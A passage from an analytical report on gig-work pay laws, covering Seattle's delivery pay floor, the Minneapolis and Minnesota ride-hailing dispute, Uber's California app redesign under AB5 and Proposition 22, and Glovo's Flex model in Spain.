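Here *d* is the percentage change in orders for each 1 percent increase in pay per delivery, and it is negative because orders fall as pay rises. The percentage change in the number of couriers for each 1 percent increase in hourly earnings is *s*. If *d* is −0.3 and *s* is 1, a 10 percent raise per delivery increases hourly earnings by 3.5 percent. Hourly earnings don't change if entry is completely free, which makes *s* infinite, or if *d* is −1, because the lost orders then cancel the raise even if no new couriers join.

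The economists think free entry was the main cause in Seattle. Within three months, couriers who had started after the law were making most of the deliveries there, while in the rest of the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers. But newcomers' deliveries grew at nearly the same rate in Seattle as elsewhere. Their share rose because established couriers made fewer deliveries, so the rise in their share is weaker evidence that the higher pay attracted extra people.

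The law's rules on access may also have shifted some work from the busiest couriers to newcomers, because the busiest couriers lost DoorDash's priority programs on the same day that the pay floor began. That could have happened even if pay had stayed the same. The study measures the combined effect of the whole law, so it can't show how much came from the pay floor alone.

Free entry also canceled out raises that Uber itself made, according to a study by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle that An and colleagues cite. Uber had no new law to campaign against in that case, so a raise can fail even when the platform wants it to succeed. However, a result from ride-hailing may not fully apply to delivery.

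### The city's report

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards reached a more favorable view in *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026). The law requires platforms to send the agency data on their couriers and deliveries. The report covers 92,801 workers at the five largest companies from January 2024 to June 2025, and about 15 million offers, according to GeekWire.

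Couriers averaged $15.98 per logged-in hour before tips and after expenses, including mileage. With tips and bonuses, they made $19.98, almost exactly the 2024 minimum wage. They spent 56.5 percent of their logged-in time on trips, far below the 85 percent needed for the per-minute rate to add up to the minimum wage. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, hourly pay before tips rose from $15.29 to $16.29, and weekly offers rose 3.2 percent to about 203,000.

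These increases are between two periods after the law began, so they don't measure its effect. According to the report, completed offers fell in the first weeks. DoorDash estimated that it lost 590,000 orders between February and May 2024, or about 34,000 a week. If that is right, the later growth of about 6,300 offers a week across all five companies replaced only a small part of the loss. The comparison is rough because one offer can contain several orders.

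The city relied on research from the UC Berkeley Labor Center for couriers' earnings before the law, which the center put as low as $3.17 an hour in 2022. Comparing that figure with $15.98 probably exaggerates the improvement, because both figures appear to leave out tips and customers tipped less after the law. Tips fell from as much as 48.8 percent of couriers' earnings to about 14 percent.

An and colleagues followed couriers who were already delivering often, while the city's average also includes newcomers and occasional couriers. It also covers a company that mainly offers scheduled package deliveries and had the highest hourly pay of the five companies. A newcomer who makes $20 an hour adds to couriers' total earnings, but she may be taking deliveries from someone in the study.

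The two sources also measure waiting differently. The city counts a gap between deliveries only if it is shorter than an hour, since it reasons that someone idle for longer may not be working. Grubhub reported an average wait of 102 minutes between orders after the law began. Many of those waits would be missing from the city's data, which makes hourly pay look higher if the couriers were trying to work.

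The city criticized the Gridwise data because workers choose to use the app and tend to work more than average. It put the study's sample at about 4 percent of the workers in its own report, but that figure counts couriers from all over Washington, so the Seattle sample is even smaller. Unlike the city's larger dataset, though, the study has data on the same couriers before the law and on a comparison group outside Seattle. It is therefore better evidence of how the law affected established couriers in its first six months, while the city's report better shows what couriers in general earned afterwards.

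DoorDash's own figures, in *Two Years Later* (2026), are more negative than those in either source. The company claimed that its Seattle couriers earned over 20 percent less per logged-in hour in 2024 than in 2023, and nearly 25 percent less in the first three quarters of 2025. It put the average wait between offers at about 20 minutes in September 2025, almost five times as long as two years earlier.

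DoorDash has complete records from before and after the law, so these numbers could be accurate. But it used them to argue for changing the law, and it gave percentages without dollar amounts. The drop it reported in hourly earnings is hard to reconcile with the Gridwise averages, which suggest a modest increase among the busiest couriers across all apps. Part of any decline would come from DoorDash's own decisions to charge customers more and suggest smaller tips.

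## Minneapolis and the threat to leave the market

In March 2024, Minneapolis passed a pay floor for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft said they would leave, but neither did. In May, before the floor took effect, the Minnesota Legislature set a lower one for the whole state and took away the city's power to set its own.

### Two vetoes in 2023

The dispute began with a state bill, passed by the legislature in May 2023, to guarantee drivers $1.45 per mile and $0.34 per minute with a passenger. CBS News reported that Uber threatened to stop operating outside the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Gov. Walz vetoes rideshare bill, his first veto in five sessions*, Lyft made a similar threat, and both companies predicted that fares would rise by at least 50 percent. Uber said a 10-mile ride between the two downtowns would cost close to $50. If that ride took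 20 minutes, the driver's minimum would have been about $21, less than half the fare.

Governor Tim Walz vetoed the bill on May 25. In his veto letter, Walz (2023) argued that the bill could make Minnesota one of the most expensive states for ride-hailing and hurt people who depend on the service, including those with disabilities and those without cars. He did not mention Uber's threat, though KARE 11 (2024), a local television station, reported that he believed the companies would carry it out. He also ordered a study of drivers' pay.

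The Minneapolis City Council then voted 7 to 5 in August to pass its own pay floor of $1.40 per mile and $0.51 per minute for the part of each ride inside the city. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. He had instead secured a promise from Uber that its drivers would make the city's $15 minimum wage and at least $5 per trip, Fortune (2023) reported. Lyft did not make the same promise.

### From the override to the state law

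Elections that November gave the council a more progressive majority. It passed the same rates again on March 7, 2024, and overrode Frey's second veto a week later by ten votes to three. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Uber, Lyft say they’ll leave May 1 after Minneapolis City Council overrides* (2024) reported that Uber would leave the entire metro area, including the airport, while Lyft would leave only Minneapolis.

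On April 11 the council postponed the pay floor from May 1 to July 1 to give new ride-hailing companies time to start up, and Uber and Lyft postponed their exit to the same day. Lyft had called the state's study "dishonest" a month earlier. By April 11, both companies were offering to stay if the city adopted the study's rates, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minneapolis City Council votes to delay start of rideshare wage ordinance* (2024).

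Walz and leading legislators announced a deal on May 18, and the legislature passed it the next day, the last of its session. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 181C. Transportation Network Companies* requires companies to pay drivers at least $1.28 per mile and $0.31 per minute with a passenger, and no less than $5 per ride. It also bars local governments from regulating drivers' pay or requiring companies to hand over data about it. The council repealed its ordinance on May 23, and the state law took effect on December 1.

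### What the threat was worth on one trip

The state published its study the day after the council's March 7 vote. In *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standard Options*, Parrott and Reich (2024) analyzed more than 18 million trips from 2022, using much the same method as their earlier work for New York. The average trip in the metro area covered 7.87 miles and took 14.64 minutes. The table gives the minimum pay for that trip under each proposal, assuming for the city's rates that the whole trip took place inside Minneapolis.

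| Proposal | Per mile | Per minute | Minimum for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bill vetoed in 2023 | $1.45 | $0.34 | $16.39 |
| City ordinance | $1.40 | $0.51 | $18.48 |
| Frey's counter-offer in 2024 | $1.20 | $0.35 | $14.57 |
| Study, minimum wage after expenses | $0.89 | $0.487 | $14.13 |
| Study, with benefits such as health insurance | $1.207 | $0.487 | $16.63 |
| State law | $1.28 | $0.31 | $14.61 |

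Drivers earned an average of $12.87 for such a trip in 2022. The ordinance would have raised that by $5.61, or 44 percent, and the state law raised it by $1.74, or 14 percent. The companies therefore saved $3.87 on an average trip within the city.

In exchange, the companies accepted a pay floor everywhere else in Minnesota. By these averages, the state law cost them more than the city ordinance would have if less than about 31 percent of the metro area's trips took place in Minneapolis ($1.74 ÷ $5.61). About two thirds of the trips were in the county that contains Minneapolis, but that county also includes the airport and many suburbs, so the city's own share could be above or below 31 percent. The ban on local rules may have been worth more to the companies than the lower rate, because it also protects them from future increases by a city council.

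The study supported the companies' complaint that the city's rate was higher than necessary. Council members wanted drivers to make the equivalent of the $15.57 minimum wage after expenses. The median driver in the metro area had made $13.63 an hour in 2022, and Parrott and Reich calculated that paying $14.13 for the average trip would close the gap. The ordinance's main sponsor, Robin Wonsley, relied on a different study, which had no data from the companies.

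But $14.13 is enough only if drivers stay as busy as they were in 2022, when they had a passenger for 57.7 percent of their logged-in time. Parrott and Reich expected higher pay to attract more drivers and lower that share. Based on their figures for expenses, the state's rate falls short of the minimum wage once the share drops below about 54 percent. The city's rate would have been enough down to about 36 percent.

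Frey pointed out that the state's rate was almost the same as his own offer, which the council had rejected. The state's rate is 4 cents higher on the average trip. Council member Jeremiah Ellison answered that the state would not have acted without pressure from the city. Frey is right about the rate, but his offer would have covered only Minneapolis, so drivers in St. Paul and the suburbs gained from the longer dispute.

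### Why the threat worked

Uber and Lyft were the only licensed ride-hailing companies in Minneapolis, and their arrival had greatly shrunk the local taxi business. Riders who couldn't drive had few alternatives. Council member Linea Palmisano said some of them relied on the apps to get to work, medical care and school, and she accused her colleagues of gambling with their rides.

The state could also overrule the council, so the companies didn't need to persuade it. Walz and Democratic legislators feared that voters would blame them if the apps disappeared before the November election, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minneapolis wonders* (2024). Republicans already wanted to stop cities from setting drivers' pay.

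In Route Fifty's *Drivers score win against Uber and Lyft in Minnesota* (2024), Laura Padin of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, called state bans on local pay rules a typical tactic of the companies. Michigan Public (2024) reported that after Seattle set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers, Uber and Lyft lobbied for a Washington State law that included a pay floor but kept drivers as independent contractors. The companies won less in Minnesota, where the law doesn't settle whether drivers are employees.

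### Would they have left?

The city's rate was not unusually high compared with places where the companies already operated. Parrott and Reich calculated that the same average trip would have paid at least $19.25 in New York City and $21.86 in Seattle in 2024. Walz had argued that those cities were much more expensive to live in, and their riders may be willing to pay more. Data on Minnesota fares would have helped settle this, but Uber and Lyft did not give the economists any.

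A rough calculation suggests that the companies would have lost much less business by staying than by leaving. If they kept 25 percent of each fare, close to the margin they reported nationally, a trip that paid the driver $12.87 would cost the rider $17.16, and adding the whole $5.61 raise would increase the fare by 33 percent. Parrott and Reich cite studies of Uber riders in four cities, where a 1 percent increase in fares reduced rides by between 0.33 and 0.66 percent. At 0.5 percent, the companies would have lost about a sixth of their rides in the city by staying, compared with all of them by leaving.

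This leaves out insurance and other costs that the companies pay from their share, so they may have had less to lose than it suggests. A company can also have good reason to leave a city where it could still make money, if its departure discourages other cities from passing similar rules or persuades a legislature to step in. If the threat to leave succeeds, the company can stay and loses almost nothing.

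New competitors were the other risk. By mid-April, four companies had applied for licenses in Minneapolis and several more were interested, including a driver-owned cooperative. None was close to replacing Uber and Lyft. That December, according to Sahan Journal (2024), the start-up Hich had nearly 500 active drivers and another, Moov, had about 140. Parrott and Reich estimated that the state had 12,000 or more ride-hailing drivers at the start of the year. One driver said that the smaller apps might pay more but that getting a ride would take much longer. The wait would have shortened if Uber and Lyft had both left, because their riders would have needed another service. If only one had left, the other would probably have taken most of its business.

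Uber and Lyft had carried out such a threat before. They left Austin, Texas, in 2016 after the city pushed for fingerprint checks on drivers, and returned in 2017 after the state legislature overrode the city's rule (Fortune, 2024). The Austin dispute was about background checks rather than pay, but it ended the same way as the one in Minneapolis. It made the Minneapolis threat easier to believe, because the companies had shown they would give up a large city's business for about a year while they waited for a state to act.

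Uber's 2023 threat to leave the rest of Minnesota ended differently. The bill was vetoed, and Uber stayed when a 2024 law set lower minimum pay. For the average trip outside the metro area, which was 4.47 miles and 10.45 minutes, the bill would have required $10.03, and the law requires $8.96. If the threat was sincere, the most Uber was willing to pay for that trip was between those two figures, which are only $1.07 apart. Uber may also have been bluffing, since the veto left the threat untested.

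### Changing the rule instead of the app

Platforms responded in New York and Seattle by changing their apps, but in Minneapolis, Uber and Lyft got the rule itself changed without altering the app. Comparing the app's settings before and after the March vote would therefore miss the companies' response, which cut the minimum by a fifth.

In the other cases too, the rules that platforms adapt to may already reflect their objections. New York's 53 percent threshold for ride-hailing, for example, was partly a concession to the companies. A pay floor that causes little change in an app may be well designed, or the companies may have weakened it before it took effect. Companies can also change their apps while opposing a rule, as DoorDash did with its surcharge in Seattle.

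### After the law took effect

The state law lets a company average a driver's pay over as many as 14 days, and Uber and Lyft both chose to do so. Suppose a driver makes two average trips, one paying $18 and the other $12. Her $30 total is above the $29.22 minimum for the pair, so the company owes her nothing extra. If it had to meet the minimum on each trip, it would owe her another $2.61 for the second one.

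Drivers at the Minneapolis–St. Paul airport told Sahan Journal in the law's first days that they had seen no increase in pay. Many had expected every trip to pay the new rate. Uber's spokeswoman, Freddi Goldstein, said the company would pay any shortfall at the end of each 14-day period. The drivers complained before the first period ended, so their complaints don't show whether the law raised anyone's pay.

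Predictions of the raise ranged from 14 percent, in an analysis by a union and the news site Minnesota Reformer, to 20 percent, announced by Democratic legislators. Goldstein told the Minnesota Star Tribune that fares could rise by up to 25 percent. On the assumptions used above, the average raise of $1.74 would account for a fare increase of about 10 percent, although the law also requires companies to buy accident insurance for drivers.

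No public figures show what happened to fares, trips or drivers' earnings. The companies must keep trip records for three years, but the law does not require them to publish any, and cities can no longer demand them. Drivers receive a receipt for every trip showing the rider's fare and their own pay, so a group of them could pool their receipts, much as New York drivers did with screenshots of lockouts.

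The law would not prevent most lockouts like New York's. Its protections against deactivation generally start only after a driver has lost access for more than 24 hours, and they exempt shutdowns for "economic reasons" that don't target particular drivers. But the companies have little reason to lock drivers out in Minnesota, since they don't have to pay for waiting time and a drop in utilization does not raise the minimum pay rate.

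The rates have stayed the same since December 2024. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2026) announced that they will rise by 3.99 percent on January 1, 2027, in the first of the law's yearly adjustments for inflation. That will bring the minimum for the average metro trip to about $15.20, still more than $3 below what Minneapolis had approved for 2024.

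## Uber redesigns its California app to keep drivers contractors

In California, unlike in Minneapolis, Uber changed its app as well as getting the law changed. From December 2019 it gave drivers more say over which trips they took and what they charged, to support its argument that they were running their own businesses. Two courts found that these changes didn't solve its legal problem. In November 2020 voters exempted the company from the law, and by May 2021 it had withdrawn or restricted the most important new features.

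### The ABC test

California's Assembly Bill 5 (AB5) grew out of a dispute at Dynamex, a courier company that treated its drivers as employees until 2004 and then made them contractors to save money. In *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2018), the California Supreme Court adopted the ABC test for the state's rules on wages and hours. AB5 extended the test to the rest of California's labor code and to unemployment insurance from January 1, 2020. It also let the state attorney general and some city attorneys seek court orders against companies that misclassify workers.

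The test presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat her as a contractor, a company must prove all three of these points, known as prongs:

- (A) she is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice;
- (B) her work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- (C) she is customarily engaged in an independent trade or business of the same kind.

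In *Dynamex*, the court illustrated prong B with two examples. A plumber who fixes a leak in a shop is doing work outside the shop's usual business, while a decorator who regularly works on a bakery's cakes is doing part of the bakery's usual business.

Uber had a reasonable argument on some parts of prong A. Its drivers chose their own hours, could refuse trips and could run Lyft's app at the same time. More than half drove 12 hours a week or less, according to one of Uber's expert witnesses. But the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2020) lists many ways Uber still controlled drivers. It set the base, time and distance rates, tracked drivers' speed and braking, and could deactivate drivers with low ratings. Until late 2019, it also generally showed drivers the destination only after they had accepted a trip, and counted refusals against their status in its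 rewards program, Uber Pro.

On prong C, drivers had few ways to build a business of their own through the app. They couldn't set prices, take cash or pick up passengers who hailed them on the street. Prong B was the hardest for Uber to meet, because the company advertised rides, collected the fares and made money when drivers carried passengers.

### Project Luigi

Uber's chief technology officer, Thuan Pham, recruited staff from the legal, marketing, technology and operations teams for Project Luigi, an effort to rebuild the app with features that would help show drivers were independent. An October 2019 email seen by The Washington Post described it as a "critical project around AB5", according to Competition Policy International. Bradley Tusk, an Uber investor who had worked for the company as a strategist, said of Uber in PYMNTS's *Uber said to launch secret app for CA drivers to skirt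 AB5* that without the claim that drivers operate on their own, "they have no argument on their worker classification".

Uber's public explanation was similar. In *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, its December 2019 announcement to drivers, Uber cited both their feedback and "the passing of new laws" as reasons for the features, which it limited to California. In a January email, it told riders that their prices would work differently "due to a new state law".

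The table matches the main changes to the prongs. Uber's announcements didn't name the prongs, so the last column is an inference from what each change did.

| Change | Introduced | Prong it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers see destination, time, distance and estimated pay before accepting | December 2019 | A and C |
| Refusing trips no longer lowers Uber Pro status | December 2019 | A |
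| Riders can mark a driver as a favorite and book her in advance | December 2019 to early 2020 | C |
| Riders see a price range, and the final fare depends on actual time and distance | January 2020 | A and C |
| Drivers set their own fare multiplier | tests from January 2020, wider use from July | A and C |
| Drivers can buy a "Drive Pass" instead of paying Uber a fee on each trip | by 2020 | B |

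Uber also replaced fixed upfront prices in California with a price range. It had quoted riders fixed prices since 2016, which separated what the rider paid from what the driver earned, as Axios' *Uber rolls out changes to California ride-hailing in wake of new law* (2020) explains. Under the new system, the fare depended on the time and distance of the trip, and Uber took 25 percent of an ordinary fare. That made Uber look more like an agent taking a commission on a driver's sale.

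Uber first tested driver-set fares at the airports in Sacramento, Palm Springs and Santa Barbara. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that drivers could raise the fare in steps of 10 percent, up to five times the base rate, and that the app matched riders with the lowest fare. Uber's *Bakersfield Drivers* (2020) describes a later version that let drivers choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3.0. If Uber's rates came to $20 for a trip, a driver who chose 1.5 would charge $30. The rider could accept that price or ask the app to look for another driver.

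Uber also worded its contract to describe the company and the driver as independent enterprises, each providing a service "outside the usual course of business of the other", which repeats the language of prong B almost word for word. Such wording has little effect under the ABC test.

### Higher prices and refused trips

Some drivers at the Sacramento airport agreed to charge double, but others set lower prices and took the passengers, according to Vice's *Uber gave its independent drivers some freedom*. Drivers in the early tests reported earning less overall. When riders can choose the cheapest of many waiting drivers, letting drivers set prices may only lead them to undercut one another.

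The same feature was worth much more when drivers were scarce. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Rolling Back Driver Features in California* describes a San Diego driver who took only trips at more than twice the standard rate in early 2021 and made about $40 to $50 an hour, though he was also getting weekly bonuses. The site checked his pay statement.

Seeing the destination was useful to almost any driver. Nicole Moore of Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association in Los Angeles, said that drivers could now tell whether a three-hour wait at the airport would lead to a three-minute ride or a 40-minute one. Riders who wanted short trips had a harder time getting a driver. San Francisco Chronicle reporter Carolyn Said reported that some advocates for minorities and low-income residents feared drivers would avoid places such as East Oakland, which already had poor transport. Uber told drivers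 that refusing trips solely to avoid particular neighborhoods broke its rules and state law, but it would be difficult to prove that motive from a single refusal.

By April 2021, a third of Uber's California drivers were declining more than 80 percent of their trip requests, according to company figures in Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*.

### Two courts reject the redesign

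In May 2020, California's attorney general and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued Uber and Lyft for misclassifying their drivers as contractors. Uber argued that it was a technology company whose business was the app, and that drivers were customers who used the app to find passengers. It said driving was therefore outside the usual course of its business.

Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court rejected this argument on August 10. His *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions* (2020) calls it circular, because Uber counted only its technology staff as employees and then inferred that everyone else did a different kind of work. Schulman ordered both companies to stop classifying drivers as contractors while the case continued. He wrote in a footnote that the redesign might have some bearing on the other prongs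 but did not affect prong B. He didn't examine A or C, because Uber had to satisfy all three.

The Court of Appeal upheld the order in October and examined the new features more closely. It noted that drivers could set their multipliers only within Uber's limits. It was also unimpressed by Drive Pass, a subscription that gave drivers a certain number of trip requests over seven days. Uber hadn't shown that the passes were a significant part of its business or that any driver used them exclusively. It could have argued more plausibly that it sold access to an app, not rides, if it had earned its money from subscriptions. Refusing a request also used up part of a driver's pass. The government lawyers argued that this encouraged drivers to accept every trip, which would count against Uber.

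The features gave drivers some real control, but they couldn't change the fact that Uber sold rides. Uber probably still had reason to work on prongs A and C, because it would have needed to satisfy both if a court had accepted its argument on B. The features also helped Uber appeal to drivers and voters.

Uber's legal positions were hard to reconcile. It told the state court that AB5 didn't apply to it while arguing in federal court that the law unconstitutionally targeted companies like it.

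The Court of Appeal suspended the injunction during the appeal, on the condition that each company's chief executive swear that the company had a plan to comply within 30 days if the companies lost both the appeal and the ballot vote. They lost the appeal but won the vote, so the injunction never took effect.

### What Proposition 22 gave drivers

Uber, Lyft and DoorDash began preparing a ballot measure long before the ruling. Hawkins (2019), in *Uber, Lyft, and DoorDash kick off $90 million fight*, reported its launch in the same month as the Project Luigi email, so Uber was redesigning the app while trying to replace the law. The gig companies eventually spent more than $200 million, then a national record for a ballot measure. The measure, Proposition 22, passed on November 3, 2020 with nearly 60 percent of the vote.

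The measure replaced the ABC test for app-based drivers and couriers with easier conditions. These workers are contractors if the company lets them choose their hours, decline particular requests without losing access to the app, and work for competitors or in other jobs. Uber could meet those conditions without letting drivers set prices or see destinations.

In return, drivers got a pay floor based on trip time, which here runs from accepting a trip to completing it. Over each two-week period, a driver must earn at least

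minimum earnings = 1.2 × local minimum wage × hours of trip time + $0.30 × miles driven during trip time

Suppose a driver in Los Angeles, where the minimum wage was $15 in 2020, logs in for 40 hours. She spends 24 of them on trips, driving 400 miles. Her guarantee is $432 for time and $120 for mileage, or $552 in total. That is $23 per hour of trip time but only $13.80 per logged-in hour, which is below the minimum wage. If driving costs 56 cents a mile, the federal tax allowance for 2021, her guaranteed income drops to $8.20 per logged-in hour, before the cost of driving between trips.

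The health insurance subsidy also depends on trip time. Drivers must average 25 hours of trips a week to get the full amount, according to *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support* (Hiltzik, 2021). A driver who spends 60 percent of logged-in time on trips would need to be logged in for almost 42 hours a week.

### The 2021 reversal

On April 8, 2021, Uber announced in *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) that it was ending driver-set fares in California and bringing back fixed prices for riders. Uber also replaced its 25 percent fee with a variable one, equal to what the rider paid minus what the driver earned.

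Uber's example was a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco. Under the old system, the rider paid $19.10, Uber kept $4.78 and the driver received $14.33 (the figures are rounded). The driver would still get $14.33 under the new system, so Uber was right that this wasn't a pay cut. But if Uber quoted the rider $24, it would keep $9.67, and the driver would get none of the increase.

On May 18, Uber also restricted access to trip details, again penalizing drivers who turned down trips. Drivers could see the fare, distance and destination in advance only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, and cancellations counted as refusals.

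Around the same time, drivers said pay for trips from the Los Angeles and San Diego airports had fallen from about 60 cents a mile to 32 cents. Uber told Hiltzik it wanted to make earnings from short and medium trips more consistent and the airport queue faster.

### Law or reliability?

The timing suggests that Uber introduced the features mainly for legal and political reasons. It built them only for California just before AB5 took effect, cited them in court, and began removing them five months after voters passed Proposition 22. Veena Dubal, a law professor and critic of the company, told Hiltzik that Uber had used the features to win drivers' support for the measure and that she was not surprised it had since dropped them.

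Uber said the features had made the service unreliable. Its best evidence was that when riders were matched with a driver charging more than the standard rate, 80 percent declined and did not request another Uber ride. This figure covers only the last few months before the announcement, and Uber didn't say how many riders turned down equally high surge prices. But it suggests that driver-set fares were losing the company business.

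Uber also reported that rider cancellations had risen 117 percent in a year and pickup times were up 56 percent. These figures are weaker evidence because the pandemic had disrupted both supply and demand. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in May 2021 that driver supply was lagging behind demand across the country, including in states that never had the California features. Comparing California with those states would have helped separate the effect of the features from that of the driver shortage, but Uber's announcement did not include such a comparison.

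Both explanations can be true. Uber had more than 311,000 drivers in California in 2019, so annoying some riders was worthwhile if it helped the company avoid employing those drivers. After the vote, Uber had much less reason to annoy riders. The reversal is good evidence that the legal benefit had kept the features in place, but it doesn't show that Uber made up the reliability problems.

Uber kept the freedoms that Proposition 22 required, which supports this reading. Drivers could still choose their hours, use other apps and refuse trips without losing access. Uber removed or restricted only features that the measure didn't require. Even the five-out-of-ten rule appears to comply, because a driver who refuses too often loses information but can still use the app.

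Glovo, a delivery company, later made similar changes to its app in Spain to keep its couriers self-employed.

### California since the reversal

In July 2022 Uber announced upfront fares, which again show drivers the destination before they accept a trip, along with a fixed payment. An algorithm sets the payment, which no longer has to follow a published rate per mile and minute. Uber can raise the offer for a trip that drivers tend to refuse, or lower it for a popular one. This may explain why Uber could show destinations again after saying that showing them had caused too many refusals.

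Drivers have called the upfront fare system a black box. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers protest Uber's black box fare system* cites an estimate that ride-hailing drivers' average monthly income fell 17 percent in 2023, the system's first full year. The system may have contributed, but monthly income would also fall if more drivers joined or if each drove fewer hours.

Proposition 22's legality remained uncertain for more than three years. In August 2021 a trial judge ruled it unconstitutional, partly because it kept the legislature from giving drivers workers' compensation, as Fortune's *Uber and Lyft prepare for an epic legal battle* (2021) reported. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld drivers' contractor status in July 2024. The court held that the legislature's power over workers' compensation under the state constitution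 doesn't stop voters from passing laws on the subject.

AB5 also survived Uber's federal challenge. An 11-judge panel rejected the challenge in 2024, finding plausible reasons for treating ride-hailing and delivery companies differently from other gig companies, according to LAist's *California gig worker law withstands challenge from Uber at federal appeals court*. The state's misclassification case also continued, but only over conduct before Proposition 22. KQED's *Uber, Lyft Withheld Billions in Pay, Drivers Say* reported that settlement talks had begun. A settlement could bring drivers back pay for that period without making them employees now.

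Since January 2026, another state law, AB 1340, has allowed ride-hailing drivers to unionize and bargain with the companies while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they must carry. Drivers can now try to negotiate pay for on-call time, which Proposition 22 doesn't guarantee.

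## Glovo's free log-in model after Spain's Rider Law

Glovo, founded in Barcelona in 2015, is the largest food delivery app in Spain. The Rider Law, which took effect in August 2021, presumes that delivery couriers are employees. Glovo removed some of the controls over couriers that had led the Supreme Court to rule against it a year earlier, and kept most of its couriers self-employed. It began employing them in January 2025, after heavy fines and a criminal complaint against its chief executive. Spanish courts still disagree about whether the redesigned app was legal.

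### The 2020 ruling

Under the old system, Glovo's couriers booked time slots in advance, and a score out of 100 determined who could book first. According to *Bending the Algorithm* (2025), a case study that draws on interviews with Glovo's managers, the score reflected customer feedback, punctuality, accepted orders and work at busy times. A courier whose score fell below 50 risked losing access to the app.

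On September 25, 2020, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that one of these couriers was an employee. Two lower courts had found that he was self-employed. He had signed a contract for self-employed people who earn more than 75 percent of their income from one client, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 805/2020* (2020).

The court's reasoning was partly about control. The courier could choose his slots and refuse orders, in theory without penalty. But if he wasn't available at the busiest times, his score dropped, and so did his chances of getting work later. The court therefore saw his freedom to choose his hours as heavily restricted, according to a teaching text from UC3M, a university in Madrid.

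The Tribunal Supremo also considered whether the business was the courier's or Glovo's. It noted that the courier didn't negotiate prices with restaurants or receive his pay from customers, and that his own equipment mattered little compared with the platform. Glovo could delete the score from its app, but it would still own the platform. Uber had a similar problem in California, where it still sold rides after adding new features for drivers.

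### The Rider Law

The government approved the Rider Law on May 11, 2021, and its presumption of employment took effect on August 12. The presumption covers couriers whose work a platform organizes through an algorithm. A company can still use self-employed couriers, but it has to prove that they work independently. In *El modelo de contratación de los riders de plataformas digitales*, Pardo Gabaldón (2025) considers the company's ability to rebut the presumption the central issue in the legal dispute.

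The law also gives works councils, which represent employees, the right to be told how a company's algorithms affect working conditions. A platform that kept its couriers self-employed could therefore avoid explaining to them, through a council, the software it used to direct their work.

*Bending the Algorithm* reports that Glovo's general manager for Spain said the company had considered employing its couriers, hiring them through fleet companies or keeping them self-employed. It kept them self-employed, although it recognized the legal risk. Glovo did not consider leaving Spain because the country accounted for nearly a third of its business.

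Glovo's lawyers looked to a 2020 European court decision about Yodel, a British parcel company. The court had listed four freedoms that suggest self-employment: using substitutes, refusing tasks, working for competitors and choosing one's own hours. Glovo then rebuilt its app to offer all four. Its chief executive, Oscar Pierre, said about 40 percent of the technology team had worked on nothing else for six months.

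Glovo hired only 2,000 of its roughly 12,000 couriers, mainly for its own online supermarkets. It told the rest to accept the new self-employed terms or lose access to the app, according to Brave New Europe's *Glovo riders protest and picket in Barcelona against “inhuman” competitive pay system*.

### What changed in the app

Glovo called the new system Flex. The table compares it with the old one.

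| Before August 2021 | Under Flex | What still shaped couriers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers booked time slots | They could log in at any time | Glovo's rates, which varied with demand |
| A score determined who booked first | No score, and no penalty for refusing orders | Competition with everyone else logged in |
| Glovo set all the pay | Couriers chose a pay multiplier | Glovo's base rates and its choice of who got each order |
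| Glovo tracked couriers and checked their clothing and profile photos | It used their location only to match them with orders | The need to be near an order |

Glovo let couriers log in without booking slots, and so gave up direct control over how many worked at once. Its general manager described the result as a "free-for-all", with too many couriers logged in and very uneven hourly earnings. The top earners under the old system lost the most, because they could no longer reserve the best hours.

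As in Seattle, idle couriers cost the platform little. Glovo now influenced how many couriers worked by paying more when it needed them. Couriers could decide when to log in, but they could no longer reserve a slot for the times when the work was worthwhile.

The Supreme Court had already accepted that couriers could formally refuse orders. Removing the score mattered more than this formal right, because the score had penalized couriers for refusing. Its removal also made the service less reliable, with more orders passed from one courier to another and more late deliveries, which suggests that couriers used their new freedom.

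Labor inspectors maintained that Glovo still penalized refusals, but Pardo Gabaldón reports that in a 2025 trial they admitted they hadn't checked this. Glovo may have favored some couriers in ways outsiders couldn't see, though there is little evidence that it kept a hidden version of the score.

**The pay multiplier.** Once a day, a courier could choose a number between 0.7 and 1.3. The app multiplied most of her pay by it:

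order pay = (base rate + distance + waiting time + bonuses for rain and rush hour) × promotions × multiplier + tip

At the same time, Glovo cut the base rate from €2.80 to €1.30 per order. A courier quoted in *Bending the Algorithm* chose a multiplier of 0.8, which reduced his pay for a 4.8-kilometer trip across Barcelona from €3.65 to €2.92. At the maximum multiplier of 1.3, he would have made about €4.75. With the old base rate and no multiplier, he would have made €5.15 for the same trip. The cut hurt most on short trips, where the base rate made up more of the pay.

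Asking for the maximum could also leave a courier without work. One chose 1.3 on the first day and received two orders in ten hours, for a total of €7. He said he had previously made €60 to €80 in a day of similar length. Suppose ten couriers are waiting for four orders and the app gives them to the four who ask for the least. A courier who asks for 1.3 gets an order only if no more than three of the others ask for less.

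Couriers and some restaurants said the app did favor low multipliers. Their accounts come mostly from the system's first days and don't show how much weight Glovo gave to price. But they are consistent with what happened at the Sacramento airport when Uber let its drivers set fares.

Couriers protested in Barcelona that August, and Glovo raised the lowest multiplier from 0.7 to 1.0. Couriers could no longer bid below Glovo's standard rates. But those who asked for more still risked getting fewer orders, so the standard rate probably became the normal price. This left Glovo with nearly as much influence over pay as before.

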